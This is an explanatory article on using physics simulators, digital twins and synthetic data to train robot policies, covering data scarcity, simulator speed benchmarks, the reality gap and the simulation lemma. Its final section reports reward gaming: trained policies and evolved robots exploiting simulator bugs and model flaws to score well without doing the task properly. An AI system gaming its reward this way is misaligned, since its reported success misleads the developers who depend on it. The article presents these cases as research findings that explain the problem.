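# Simulation and digital twins as training data for AI

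## What simulators, digital twins and synthetic data are

A simulator is a program that computes how a situation changes over time, given a starting state and a series of actions. Engineers have long used simulators to design aircraft and forecast the weather. AI developers now also use them to generate training data for systems that act in the physical world or predict it, such as robots, self-driving cars and models of the atmosphere. Synthetic data is training data generated by a program or model rather than recorded from the world. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real object, place or machine, matched to measurements of the original.

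A developer might want a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. The arm has cameras and joint sensors, and a network called a policy turns their readings into motor commands many times a second. To train the policy, the developer needs either recordings of the task or a place for the arm to practice it.

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person steers the real arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and a recorded episode that goes correctly is a demonstration. Learning to copy the actions in demonstrations is called imitation learning. As the newsletter Construction Physics described in October 2026, the network receives the images and joint positions from one moment of a demonstration and predicts the next movements, and the training program adjusts the network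 to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. The recordings fit the robot's body exactly because they were made on it. But recording occupies both a robot and a person, and the person usually can't feel what the gripper is touching.

The arm can also practice alone. In reinforcement learning, a score called the reward replaces the operator. The arm tries something, a sensor or program checks whether the cup ended up on the shelf, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Google ran a room full of arms that learned to grasp objects this way around 2016, though Construction Physics notes that such arm farms now seem rare. One reason is that after every failure somebody has to pick up the cup, or sweep it up, and put a cup back where it started. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory,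 a defining feature of the field is that physical systems generally lack an exact and inexpensive reset.

A physics engine has one. This is a simulator that computes motion and contact from the equations of mechanics. The developer describes the arm, the cup and the shelf as shapes with masses and friction coefficients, and the program advances the scene in small steps of time. Slightly simplified from the notation in *Physical AI*, each step applies two rules:

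$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the full state of the scene at step $t$, including every position, speed and contact; $a_t$ is the motor command; and $o_t$ is what the robot's cameras and sensors would register. $P$ is the physics and $O$ is the model of the sensors. The tilde means "drawn from", since either rule may include chance. To complete a simulated dataset, the developer also chooses the range of starting situations and the test that decides whether an episode counts as a success. The developer can then make the cup slip a thousand times, or replay the same moment with a heavier cup, and record contact forces that the real robot may have no sensor for.

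A simulator can also be learned from recordings instead of written as equations. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, and it can replace $P$, $O$ or both. Given a picture of the arm and the cup and a motor command, a video world model produces the frames that should follow. *Physical AI* uses "simulated data" for the output of physics engines, "generated data" for the output of learned models, and "synthetic data" for both. The distinction is useful because an engineer can usually trace a physics engine's mistake to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting, whereas the causes of a learned model's mistakes are spread across its weights.

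A real cup may not behave like the simulated one. If the cup is wet, or the shelf has a lip that nobody modeled, a policy that succeeded in every simulated attempt may drop it. Researchers use the term reality gap both for this mismatch and for the resulting loss of performance. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that an error of less than a millimeter can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it. He calls physically accurate simulation of manipulation a grand challenge in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025).

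### Digital twins in the strict and the loose sense

If the arm will work in one known kitchen, the developer can scan the kitchen, weigh the cup and load the measurements into a physics engine. Many roboticists would call the result a digital twin, but engineers in other industries often would not, because no data passes between the replica and the kitchen after the scan.

In the strict sense, a digital twin has a live, two-way link with its original. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin AI*, give the example of a wind turbine. Sensors continuously send data on the turbine's energy output, temperature and surrounding weather to a processing system, which updates a virtual replica. Engineers run simulations on the replica and use the results to adjust the real turbine. Michael Grieves introduced the concept in 2002, in a University of Michigan presentation about managing a product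 over its whole life. The practice is older than the name, and Su and colleagues trace it to the simulations that helped NASA bring the Apollo 13 crew home.

*Physical AI* uses "digital twin" in the strict sense, including for world models. A general-purpose world model becomes a digital twin only when it represents a specific physical counterpart and its operators keep updating it. The monograph uses "digital cousin" for a generated scene that preserves what matters for handling objects, such as where they stand and how they open, without copying any real room exactly.

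How much the missing link matters depends on the purpose. A three-month-old replica of the kitchen may still train the arm well, since the policy has to cope with cups in new places anyway. Three-month-old data about a turbine blade would be a poor basis for deciding whether to stop the turbine today. In both cases, visual likeness is a weak guide to usefulness. A photorealistic cabinet with its hinge in the wrong place doesn't help a robot learn to open the real one.

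### Why physical AI is short of data

Language model developers could start by collecting and cleaning text that people had already written for other reasons. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robot learning, contrasts this text with the data that robots need, which combines observations, actions, contact, failure and recovery and does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator.

Far more text than robot data is available for training. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest models now train on tens of trillions. Construction Physics cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good-quality text are accessible. Goldberg compares text with robot recordings by converting tokens into time, using a calculation by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence.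 A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest teleoperation dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings.

Collections of robot data have grown since then, partly because developers pool them. *SLA* (2026), a paper on pretraining robot models, combines six datasets, including one of household tasks in simulated kitchens. *PrimeSim* (2026) trains a world model on open and proprietary recordings from 22 kinds of robot, simulated episodes, and episodes that people recorded with handheld grippers. NVIDIA used three separate sources for GR00T 2, the robot model it presented in November 2026, and Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) lists the hours for each. Generalist, a robotics company, has collected more than half a million hours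 with low-cost recording devices that people wear while they work, according to its April 2026 post *GEN-1*.

| Stock | Source and date | Hours | Years, at 24 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images behind a vision-language model | Goldberg, August 2025 | – | about 100,000 (to read and view) |
| All videos on YouTube | Goldberg, August 2025 | – | about 35,000 |
| Largest teleoperation dataset | Goldberg, August 2025 | – | about 1 |
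| Six pooled robot datasets, partly simulated | *SLA*, November 2026 | 14,330 | 1.6 |
| Teleoperated robots, for GR00T 2 | Infobae, November 2026 | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Pooled demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot | *PrimeSim*, November 2026 | 30,110 | 3.4 |
| People wearing head cameras, for GR00T 2 | Infobae, November 2026 | 402,730 | 46 |
| People wearing recording devices | Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | over 57 |

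The head-camera videos and Generalist's recordings contain no robots. A video of a person shelving a cup shows how the cup moved, but not the force of the grip or the motor commands a robot arm would need to produce the same motion. Developers can estimate hand positions from the video and translate them to a robot's joints. *Physical AI* calls such estimates "action proxies" and warns against treating them as recorded robot actions.

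Goldberg also drew a deliberately absurd conclusion from the figures: at the 2025 collection rate, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. That rate is already out of date. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported more than 10,000 new hours a week, or nearly 60 years of recording per calendar year. At that pace, Goldberg's wait would fall to about 1,700 years. Generalist also declared in the post that data no longer limits robotics. This seems premature, since the company acknowledged in its GEN-1 post five months later that some tasks still fall short of the 99% success it reports for others.

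Nobody has shown that a robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text, and hours are a crude measure of experience. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is many times the size of the largest teleoperation dataset of the time, but all of it comes from handling parcels. A robot for homes needs data from varied tasks, objects and rooms. A simulator can help because a developer can add rooms and objects without hiring an operator for each one. It also supplies exact motor commands, which human video lacks.

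### Making data, practicing and testing

Developers use simulators in three ways, and a simulator that is good enough for one of them may be no good for another.

When the aim is training data, the simulator's output is a set of files. A planning program moves the simulated arm using the exact position of everything in the scene, and the computer saves the images and commands and discards failed attempts. The policy later learns from these files, often mixed with real recordings, and no longer needs the simulator. RoboCasa365, the simulated part of the *SLA* mixture, covers 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchen layouts. Because the data exists before training begins, people can inspect it and remove episodes with visibly wrong physics.

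During practice, the policy itself acts in the simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to what happens. This experience can't be recorded in advance, because it depends on what the policy does at that stage of its training. Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, taught its machine to walk using thousands of simulated copies running in parallel. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an NVIDIA blog post, describes researchers now moving from walking toward finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Simulator errors do more damage here than in a file of demonstrations, because trial and error favors whatever earns reward. If a bug lets the cup sink slightly into the shelf and stay there, a policy that relies on the bug scores as well as one that sets the cup down properly.

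In testing, the developer freezes the policy so that it no longer learns, runs it through a fixed set of situations and counts the successes. A test simulator that gets the success rate wrong can still be useful if it ranks better policies above worse ones, because much of development consists of choosing between versions. But it has to be independent of the training. If a robot arm has practiced with the wrong friction on the cup, a test with the same wrong friction will not expose the problem.

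### Exact and approximate simulators

Some tasks have no reality gap. The rules of chess and Go define those games completely, so a program that applies the rules correctly reproduces the game itself.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure, guided by the network, uses the rules to play out possible continuations and finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search selected and to predict the games' actual results, and the improved network plays the next round. AlphaZero went on to beat the strongest existing programs in all three games. Because the rules can be simulated exactly,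 every position and result it learned from was correct, and the supply of good data depended only on computing power. Running software against its tests also gives exact results.

Simulators of the physical world are approximate, some far more than others. For example, two solid objects cannot occupy the same space, but enforcing this strictly in a simulator makes contact hard to calculate. MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, relaxes the condition to make each step easier to solve, so simulated objects overlap slightly and contacts are a little soft. *Physical AI* describes the relaxation as harmless for many tasks. In a tight-tolerance assembly, however, a simulated part can slide into place where the real part would jam.

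Cloth poses a different difficulty because someone has to measure how stiff and slippery a particular shirt is. A method called Incremental Potential Contact guarantees, under certain assumptions, that simulated fabric never passes through itself, but it doesn't determine those properties. Weather programs solve equations of fluid motion, and as Su and colleagues explain, numerical methods of this kind divide space into a grid and approximate the solution at the grid points. Gusts smaller than a grid cell can only be estimated, and no one can measure the starting state of the whole atmosphere.

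Extra computing power could always give AlphaZero more correct experience of Go, but more practice in an approximate simulator improves a policy only up to a point, after which training may be fitting the policy to the simulator's errors. Where that point lies depends on the task. Goldberg finds that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. When the arm moves the cup through the air to the shelf, the motion is mostly geometry, which a physics engine gets nearly right. Gripping and releasing the cup in the same episode depend on contact and friction, which are harder to simulate reliably.

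## How fast simulators run and what slows them

Contact between the gripper and the cup is hard to simulate accurately and takes up much of the computing time. A physics engine advances the scene in steps of roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds and repeats the same sequence of calculations at each step.

### One step of a physics engine

The engine turns the policy's command into torques at the arm's joints, then checks for contacts. Comparing every surface in the kitchen with every other would take too long, so it first does a quick check, putting a simple box around each object and discarding the pairs whose boxes don't overlap. For the remaining pairs, a slower calculation finds the points where the surfaces meet, the direction in which they push on each other, and the size of any gap or overlap.

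Next the engine solves for the contact forces. In simplified form, the equation is

$$M\,(v^{+} - v) = \Delta t\,\tau + J^{\top}\lambda$$

Here $v$ holds the velocities of all joints and objects at the start of the step, $v^{+}$ holds their velocities at the end, $M$ holds their masses, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The engine already has $\tau$, which combines the motor torques with gravity. It has to find $\lambda$, the contact impulses (force multiplied by time), while the matrix $J^{\top}$ converts impulses at the contact points into their effect on each joint and object. Every contact must also satisfy

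$$g \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_n \ge 0, \qquad g\,\lambda_n = 0, \qquad \lVert \lambda_t \rVert \le \mu\,\lambda_n$$

where $g$ is the gap between the surfaces, $\lambda_n$ is the push at right angles to them, $\lambda_t$ is the friction along them and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. In words, surfaces can't overlap, they push only where they touch and never pull, and friction can't exceed a fixed fraction of the push. Engines approximate these conditions in different ways, and MuJoCo's slightly soft contacts are one example. Since the force under one finger changes the load on the others, most solvers start from a guess and improve it over repeated passes.

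Once the engine has the new velocities, it multiplies them by $\Delta t$ and adds the result to the positions. This takes very little compute. After one or more physics steps, the program renders an image for each camera, computes the reward and passes the observations to the policy, which returns the next action. The interval between two actions is called a control step. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid, each control step contains 20 physics steps of one millisecond.

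### Why grasping costs more than walking

Solvers struggle to simulate a robot hand holding a light object. The hand touches the object at many points at once, and most of these contacts are close to slipping, whereas a walking robot touches the ground at only a few points and is far lighter than the ground. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, explains that many combinations of finger forces would hold the object equally well, so the equations don't have a single answer, and some solvers produce false forces that jam the object in place. The difference in weight between hand and object also slows the solver down. In one test described in the survey, several common methods never reached a solution for a stack of cubes as far apart in mass as a ton and a gram.

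Simulators also slow down as the number of contacts grows. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) compares a new engine of the same name with MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics chips, on 512 copies of a scene with stacked cubes, capsules and spheres. MuJoCo Warp's time per step often grew faster than the number of contacts. The new engine was about three times as fast, and its time grew roughly in proportion to the number of contacts, because it handles each contact separately with a formula.

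Rendering camera images can take as much time as simulating physics. On an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, the humanoid simulation in *BiGym 2.0* ran at 360 to 550 control steps a second without cameras. With three cameras of only 84 by 84 pixels, it ran at 210 to 278, so the cameras took up nearly half of the time.

### Real-time factor and parallel copies

Each control step in that benchmark covers 0.02 seconds, so 360 to 550 of them a second add up to 7 to 11 simulated seconds for every second of computing. This ratio is the real-time factor. For $N$ copies of a scene that each take $n$ steps of length $\Delta t$ during $T$ seconds of computing,

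$$\text{throughput} = \frac{N\,n}{T}, \qquad \text{real-time factor} = \frac{N\,n\,\Delta t}{T}$$

A simulator can reach a very high total speed by running many copies at once, even when no single copy runs very fast. Genesis World's *Profiling simulation performance*, a documentation page for the simulator Genesis, shows a readout of 43 million steps a second over 30,000 copies, or 1,433 steps a second for each copy. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the total is 430,000 times real time, but each copy runs at only about 14 times real time. Reinforcement learning can use the full total when the task is short, because thousands of arms can try the same grasp in parallel. Simulating a single hour-long task would still take more than four minutes.

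The large totals come from moving physics from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processing units (GPUs). A CPU has a modest number of fast cores, each of which can simulate its own copy of the scene. A GPU has thousands of slower cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits simulating thousands of copies of one scene. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a cube with the physics running on CPUs, which Abuelsamen reports took 30 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs. NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Gym, which runs the physics on the GPU, reproduced the training in under an hour on one A100, a data-center GPU. Running the policy network on the same GPU also helps because it avoids copying data between the CPU and GPU at every step, as *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) explains.

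Contacts are hard to handle in this arrangement because one copy of the kitchen may have three while the next has forty. MJX, an earlier GPU version of MuJoCo, needs arrays of fixed size. Its running time therefore depends on the number of possible contacts, whether or not they occur, and developers have to cap that number by hand for each task. MuJoCo Warp allows the number of contacts to change from step to step.

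Speeds from different sources are hard to compare, partly because "step" doesn't always mean the same thing. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 730,000 steps a second for MuJoCo Warp on one consumer GPU. These are control steps of 0.02 seconds, each containing four physics steps, so the real-time factor is about 14,600. Mistaking them for physics steps would give a quarter of that. Abuelsamen argues that a speed means little without the number of copies, the GPU, the step lengths, the solver's settings, and whether the measurement includes rendering and learning. Of the 47 methods in the survey that name a GPU simulator, 19 don't even give the number of copies.

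### The Genesis speed dispute

When the Genesis team released its simulator in December 2024, it claimed a speed of 43 million steps a second. At that speed, 430,000 times real time, one hour of computing on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, would give a robot arm 49 years of simulated experience. Stone Tao, first author of the paper on the competing simulator ManiSkill3, then published a corrected benchmark that measured about 0.29 million steps a second, roughly 150 times less than claimed. That is 2,900 times real time, or about four months of experience an hour.

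The Genesis team responded with its own benchmark report, also using an RTX 4090. The report confirms that the release figure came from an arm in a static setting. It adds tests in which the arm moves at random, collides continuously, or grasps and shakes balls and cubes, and one section addresses the claim that Genesis was 150 times slower. According to a summary in Simulately's *Genesis*, a page on a website about robot simulators, Genesis ran up to 8.8 times faster than ManiSkill when a gripper held an object and followed a path. Its throughput also kept growing in proportion to the number of copies beyond 32,768.

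Those results support Genesis in comparisons with its competitors, but the 430,000 figure still isn't useful, because nobody trains a policy on an arm that stays still. In July 2026, the documentation of Genesis World, the simulator's current name, still advertised speeds 10 to 80 times those of other GPU simulators.

That month Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who had built none of the engines, compared them in *GPUSimBench*. They ran every engine on an RTX 5070, a mid-range consumer card, with rendering off and steps of 0.01 seconds. The two scenes were an arm moving to random positions and a stack of 27 cubes falling to the ground. The table converts the engines' throughput, measured at the largest number of copies each could run, to real-time factors.

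| Engine | Arm moving at random (times real time) | 27 falling cubes (times real time) |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 111,000 | 223 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 35,400 | 1,660 |
| MJX | 19,100 | 53 |
| Isaac Lab | 18,500 | 4,720 |
| ManiSkill | 1,490 | 738 |

Genesis is the fastest engine at simulating the arm, which touches very little. There it has its advertised advantage of 10 to 80 times over ManiSkill, but it is only three to six times as fast as the other three engines. With the cubes, its speed drops by a factor of 500, and Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, runs 21 times as fast. Genesis was running 2,048 copies in that test, each at about a ninth of real time. Tao was right that the headline number had little to do with training, though Genesis is fast at some things, as its team claimed.

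Speed alone is also a poor reason to choose an engine. Madrona, another simulator in the comparison, was slightly faster than Isaac Lab with the falling cubes. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball into a stack of cubes, both on a real table and in each simulator, and measured how far the simulated cubes ended up from the real ones. The average distance was between 2.5 and 5.4 centimeters for most engines, but more than two meters for Madrona, because its cubes met too little friction and kept sliding.

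### Newton and MuJoCo Warp

NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research started Newton, an open-source physics engine that reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Newton lets users choose among several solvers. MuJoCo Warp is one of the main choices for rigid objects, while others handle cables, cloth and granular ground. A simulator's name therefore no longer identifies its physics. An experiment in Isaac Lab, for example, may use NVIDIA's older PhysX engine or MuJoCo Warp, and the two make different contact errors.

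According to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, MuJoCo Warp is 252 times faster than MJX for locomotion and 475 times faster for manipulation. NVIDIA measured these speedups on its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card, and didn't specify the scenes or the number of copies. Independent measurements show smaller gaps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MuJoCo Warp was about 2 times faster than MJX with the arm and 31 times faster with the cubes. Al-Hafez and colleagues found a factor of about 2 for a humanoid, after giving MJX very simple collision shapes. NVIDIA probably chose scenes with many possible contacts, where MJX performs worst. The comparison doesn't show any speedup for developers who already use MuJoCo Warp or Isaac Lab.

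The fastest settings may also be unsuitable for delicate work. Skild AI, a robotics company, uses Newton to train policies that insert connectors and boards into server racks. It replaces MuJoCo Warp's contact calculation with a more detailed one that takes exact shapes from the design files and spreads pressure over an area of contact instead of a few points. NVIDIA gives no speed for that configuration.

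### What sets the pace of a training run

A faster simulator shortens training only to the extent that training was waiting for it. If physics takes up a fraction $p$ of a run and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole run becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

times faster. With $k = 475$, a run that spends 90% of its time on physics speeds up almost tenfold. A run that spends 5% of its time on physics speeds up by about 5%.

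In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) at Amazon's robotics laboratory worked on speeding up the learning part. They trained two models of humanoid robot to walk, using thousands of simulated copies on a single RTX 4090. Most researchers in the field use the PPO algorithm, which collects a batch of experience, updates the policy and discards the batch. Seo and colleagues used FastSAC and FastTD3, which store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. They also cut the reward to fewer than ten terms, where 20 or more are common.

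In the 15-minute training runs, the robots walked on a mix of flat and rough ground, with motor delays and random changes to their mass and friction (domain randomization, which helps policies transfer to real hardware). Simulated pushes hit them every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version that PPO struggled with. The resulting policies worked on the real robots. Short runs are useful because developers typically retrain each time the hardware exposes a mistake in the simulator. The 15 minutes cover one run and exclude the time people spent choosing the reward and settings.

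Seo and colleagues found that on rough ground, slow simulation often limited training again, and that doing more learning updates per simulation step usually shortened the run. Reusing old experience avoids some of the delay, whereas PPO has to wait for new experience before every update.

*UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) moves the physics back to the CPU and uses the GPU only for learning, so that the two don't compete for one chip. On a workstation with an RTX 4090 and a 16-core processor, UniLab completed whole training runs 3 to 10 times faster than GPU-based systems. The benefit depends on the algorithm. Under PPO, which forces simulation and learning to take turns, UniLab and a GPU-based system both needed about two hours for the same task. With FastSAC, which lets the CPU simulate while the GPU learns, UniLab trained a humanoid walking policy in three minutes.

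Much of the gain comes from scheduling. Jia and colleagues traced an earlier version of their setup on an A100 and found that the simulation spent 103 milliseconds of each 211-millisecond learning cycle waiting. Preparing the next batch of data in advance cut the wait to under one millisecond and the cycle to 136 milliseconds. When they attached MuJoCo Warp to the same software, the cycle became longer because physics and learning were sharing the GPU again. They expect smaller gains on machines with many GPUs and in tasks where rendering dominates.

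When a simulation includes soft materials, the physics computation is what limits its speed. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) presents a GPU simulator for surgical robots that handles tissue, blood and thread. On an RTX 4090, it ran 2.03 million steps a second for a cart balancing a pole, which has two moving parts, but only 8,860 for a tool pushing a soft object. Adding copies of the soft-object scene beyond about 512 did not increase the speed. During training with PPO, most of the tissue and fluid tasks ran almost as fast as they did in the simulator alone, so learning took up very little of the time. Faster learning updates would therefore save almost no time on those tasks, though a better learning algorithm could still reduce the number of steps a policy needs.

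Learning can also take longer than simulation. Abuelsamen finds that in MuJoCo Playground, a training toolkit from Google DeepMind, physics takes a few percent of each training cycle and the policy update takes most of the rest. In *BiGym 2.0*, the image-based method DrQ-v2+ took a median of 1.7 hours to run 101,000 steps. At the speeds measured with cameras on, one copy of the simulator would produce that many steps in about eight minutes.

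## Why skills learned in simulation can fail in reality

A fast simulator doesn't help if the policy trained in it fails on a real robot. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses "reality gap" only for the differences between a simulator and the world, and "performance gap" for the resulting difference in a policy's score. A large reality gap doesn't always cause a large performance gap. For example, leaving air out of a simulator matters a great deal for a drone but hardly at all for an arm moving a cup.

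### Where simulators and the world differ

Inaccurate simulation of contact is usually the suspected cause. Real surfaces deform under pressure, and friction changes with sliding speed, so a grip that holds in a simulator with few contact points and a fixed friction coefficient may slip in reality.

The contact calculation can also go badly wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that placed a can in a basket in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Within one physics step of 4 milliseconds, the can went from 0.2 to 22 meters a second with no part of the robot touching it, and flew out of the basket. The physics engine, PhysX, had mishandled tiny triangles in the basket's thin wall. It calculated an overlap of about two centimeters where the can and the wall weren't touching, then removed the overlap in a single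 step. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed the same way. Changing one threshold in the engine raised the policy's successes from 89 to 98 out of 100.

Skills learned in simulation can fail on soft objects because most robot simulators treat everything as rigid. Policies trained with *PGDG* (2026), a method for generating two-armed demonstrations, often let real cardboard boxes slip. According to the paper, the real cardboard compressed at the surface and its edges rounded off, while the simulated boxes stayed perfectly stiff. Many simulators can model soft materials, but *VIRAL* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, argues that finding the right settings for every garment, cardboard box and oil stain may take more effort than collecting real data.

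Simulated motors usually carry out the policy's commands immediately. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a soft robotic fish in simulation and measured its motor only after the fish had swum in a pool. The real motor responded about 14 milliseconds late, and the simulated motor had held its commanded position roughly 150 times as stiffly as the real one. In mobile robots, the force that the motors can produce also falls as the battery voltage drops.

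Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. A simulated depth camera returns the exact distance to a steel cup, but *Physical AI* notes that real depth sensors often return nothing for shiny surfaces. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size, although real noise depends on the distance, the surface and the robot's motion.

Finally, simulators leave out things a real robot encounters, such as debris on the floor, people who behave unpredictably and gears that wear down. They can also leave out parts of the robot's own software. Engineers often program a real arm to stop at an invisible safety boundary, and a policy trained without one may not cope when the arm suddenly stops.

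### Walking and grasping

Walking policies now routinely work on real legged robots without real training data, according to *Physical AI*. Errors in simulated contact do them little harm. Abuelsamen cites a comparison in which the choice of contact model hardly changed the speed of a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, with differences appearing only on rough, slippery terrain. Errors in simulating motors and delays matter more, since a late push from one leg can upset the whole body's balance. Developers therefore often train a small network on measurements of the real motors and use it inside the simulator.

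Grasping is hard to transfer from simulation to reality partly because it involves many simultaneous contacts. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, also cites the range of materials and the need to combine touch, joint readings and camera images. In an experiment that Abuelsamen describes, researchers trained grasping policies in simulators that matched the real robot to varying degrees. The policy from the best-matched simulator succeeded in 8 of 10 real grasps, and the policy from the worst-matched one succeeded in none.

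Ten attempts is a small sample, however, and Abuelsamen finds that most explanations of failed transfer are not based on measurements. When researchers did identify a cause, it was more often perception or the motors than contact. Skills that involve contact can also transfer successfully. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports that a policy trained in simulation to insert a hexagonal part succeeded in 95% of attempts at eight unfamiliar insertion tasks on a real robot, though parts like these are rigid and have known shapes.

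### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, puts an upper limit on how much a simulator's errors can change a policy's value. The value $V$ is the total reward the policy can expect, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the reward at every step is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, and the value in effect covers about 100 steps. That is two seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

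The lemma needs two measures of the simulator's error. The reward error $\epsilon_R$ is the largest mistake the simulator makes about the reward in any state. The transition error $\epsilon_P$ concerns what happens next. For a given state $s$ and action $a$, take every possible next state $s'$, find the difference between its real probability $P$ and its simulated probability $\hat P$, and add up the absolute differences. The largest such sum is

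$$\epsilon_P = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left| P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a) \right|$$

The same policy's real value $V$ and simulated value $\hat V$ then satisfy

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Reward errors add up over the steps. Transition errors are worse because a single one can lose all the reward that would have followed, and it can happen at any of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is why the second term contains the square of that number.

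If a simulator's rewards are exactly right and $\epsilon_P = 0.001$, it misplaces 0.05% of the probability at each step, since the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value can then be wrong by at most about 5 out of a possible 100. If $\epsilon_P = 0.02$, the simulator misplaces 1%, the limit rises to 99, and the bound is useless. The same 1% error does much less harm in a short task. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy looks only about 10 steps ahead, and the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10.

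The lemma is more pessimistic than it needs to be, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. It keeps adding errors for attempts that have already gone wrong. They proved a tighter limit:

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}$$

For $\epsilon_P = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a limit of about 50 instead of 99. No general limit can be lower, because some tasks reach it. For example, a robot arm might earn a reward of 1 for every step it holds a cup. In the simulator it never drops the cup, but in reality it drops it with a probability of 1% at each step and can never pick it up again. Its value is 100 in the simulator and about 50 in reality.

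The harder question for developers is how much worse a policy trained in the simulator will be than the best policy for the real world. Lobel and Parr show that the limit on this shortfall is twice as large. In the example it is 99.5 out of 100, which again guarantees almost nothing.

Real losses are often much smaller, partly because $\epsilon_P$ does not depend on how far apart the simulated and real states are. If a simulator with no randomness puts the cup a micrometer from where it really lands, it assigns all the probability to the wrong state, and $\epsilon_P$ takes its largest possible value of 2. That error would not affect any policy's performance. The lemma also uses the largest error anywhere, including in states that the policy never visits. Aljalbout and colleagues describe experiments in which models that were most accurate in high-reward situations gave better control than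 models that were equally accurate everywhere.

A policy can also recover from errors, which the arm in the worst case cannot. Maloney and colleagues trained their robotic fish in a simulation with the wrong motor and water that formed no wake. They then mistakenly set the real fish's frequency limit 1.5 times higher than in training. The fish still came within 20 centimeters of its target in 20 of 30 runs, including 7 of the 8 in which they disturbed it. Its policy kept measuring the remaining distance and steering to reduce it, so each stroke could make up for errors in the one before.

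### How training exploits a simulator's mistakes

Feedback protects less against a simulator's errors when training favors behaviors that benefit from them. If a simulator overrates some behaviors and underrates others at random, its average score across all behaviors will be about right. But reinforcement learning keeps the highest-scoring behaviors, which are disproportionately the overrated ones. A longer search is also more likely to find a rare bug in the simulator.

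*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from researchers who improve designs by simulated evolution, another trial-and-error method. In one, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced very small bodies, whose lowest cells sank through the ground during the long steps before the program detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells back up, adding energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers had to set a minimum body size, change the rule for the time step and add damping at the ground. After using reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, OpenAI also reported that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit the physics engine.

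A policy can exploit a simulator even when the simulator has no bug. The water model that Maloney and colleagues used calculates thrust from the speed of the tail alone, so a tiny, fast flutter pushes the robotic fish as hard as a wide, slow stroke. A policy with direct control of the motor settled on the flutter, which lay largely outside the range of motions they had used to fit the model. They switched to a policy that could only choose among slower, rhythmic strokes, and that policy swam in the pool. They never tested the fluttering policy in water, so nobody knows whether it would have failed.

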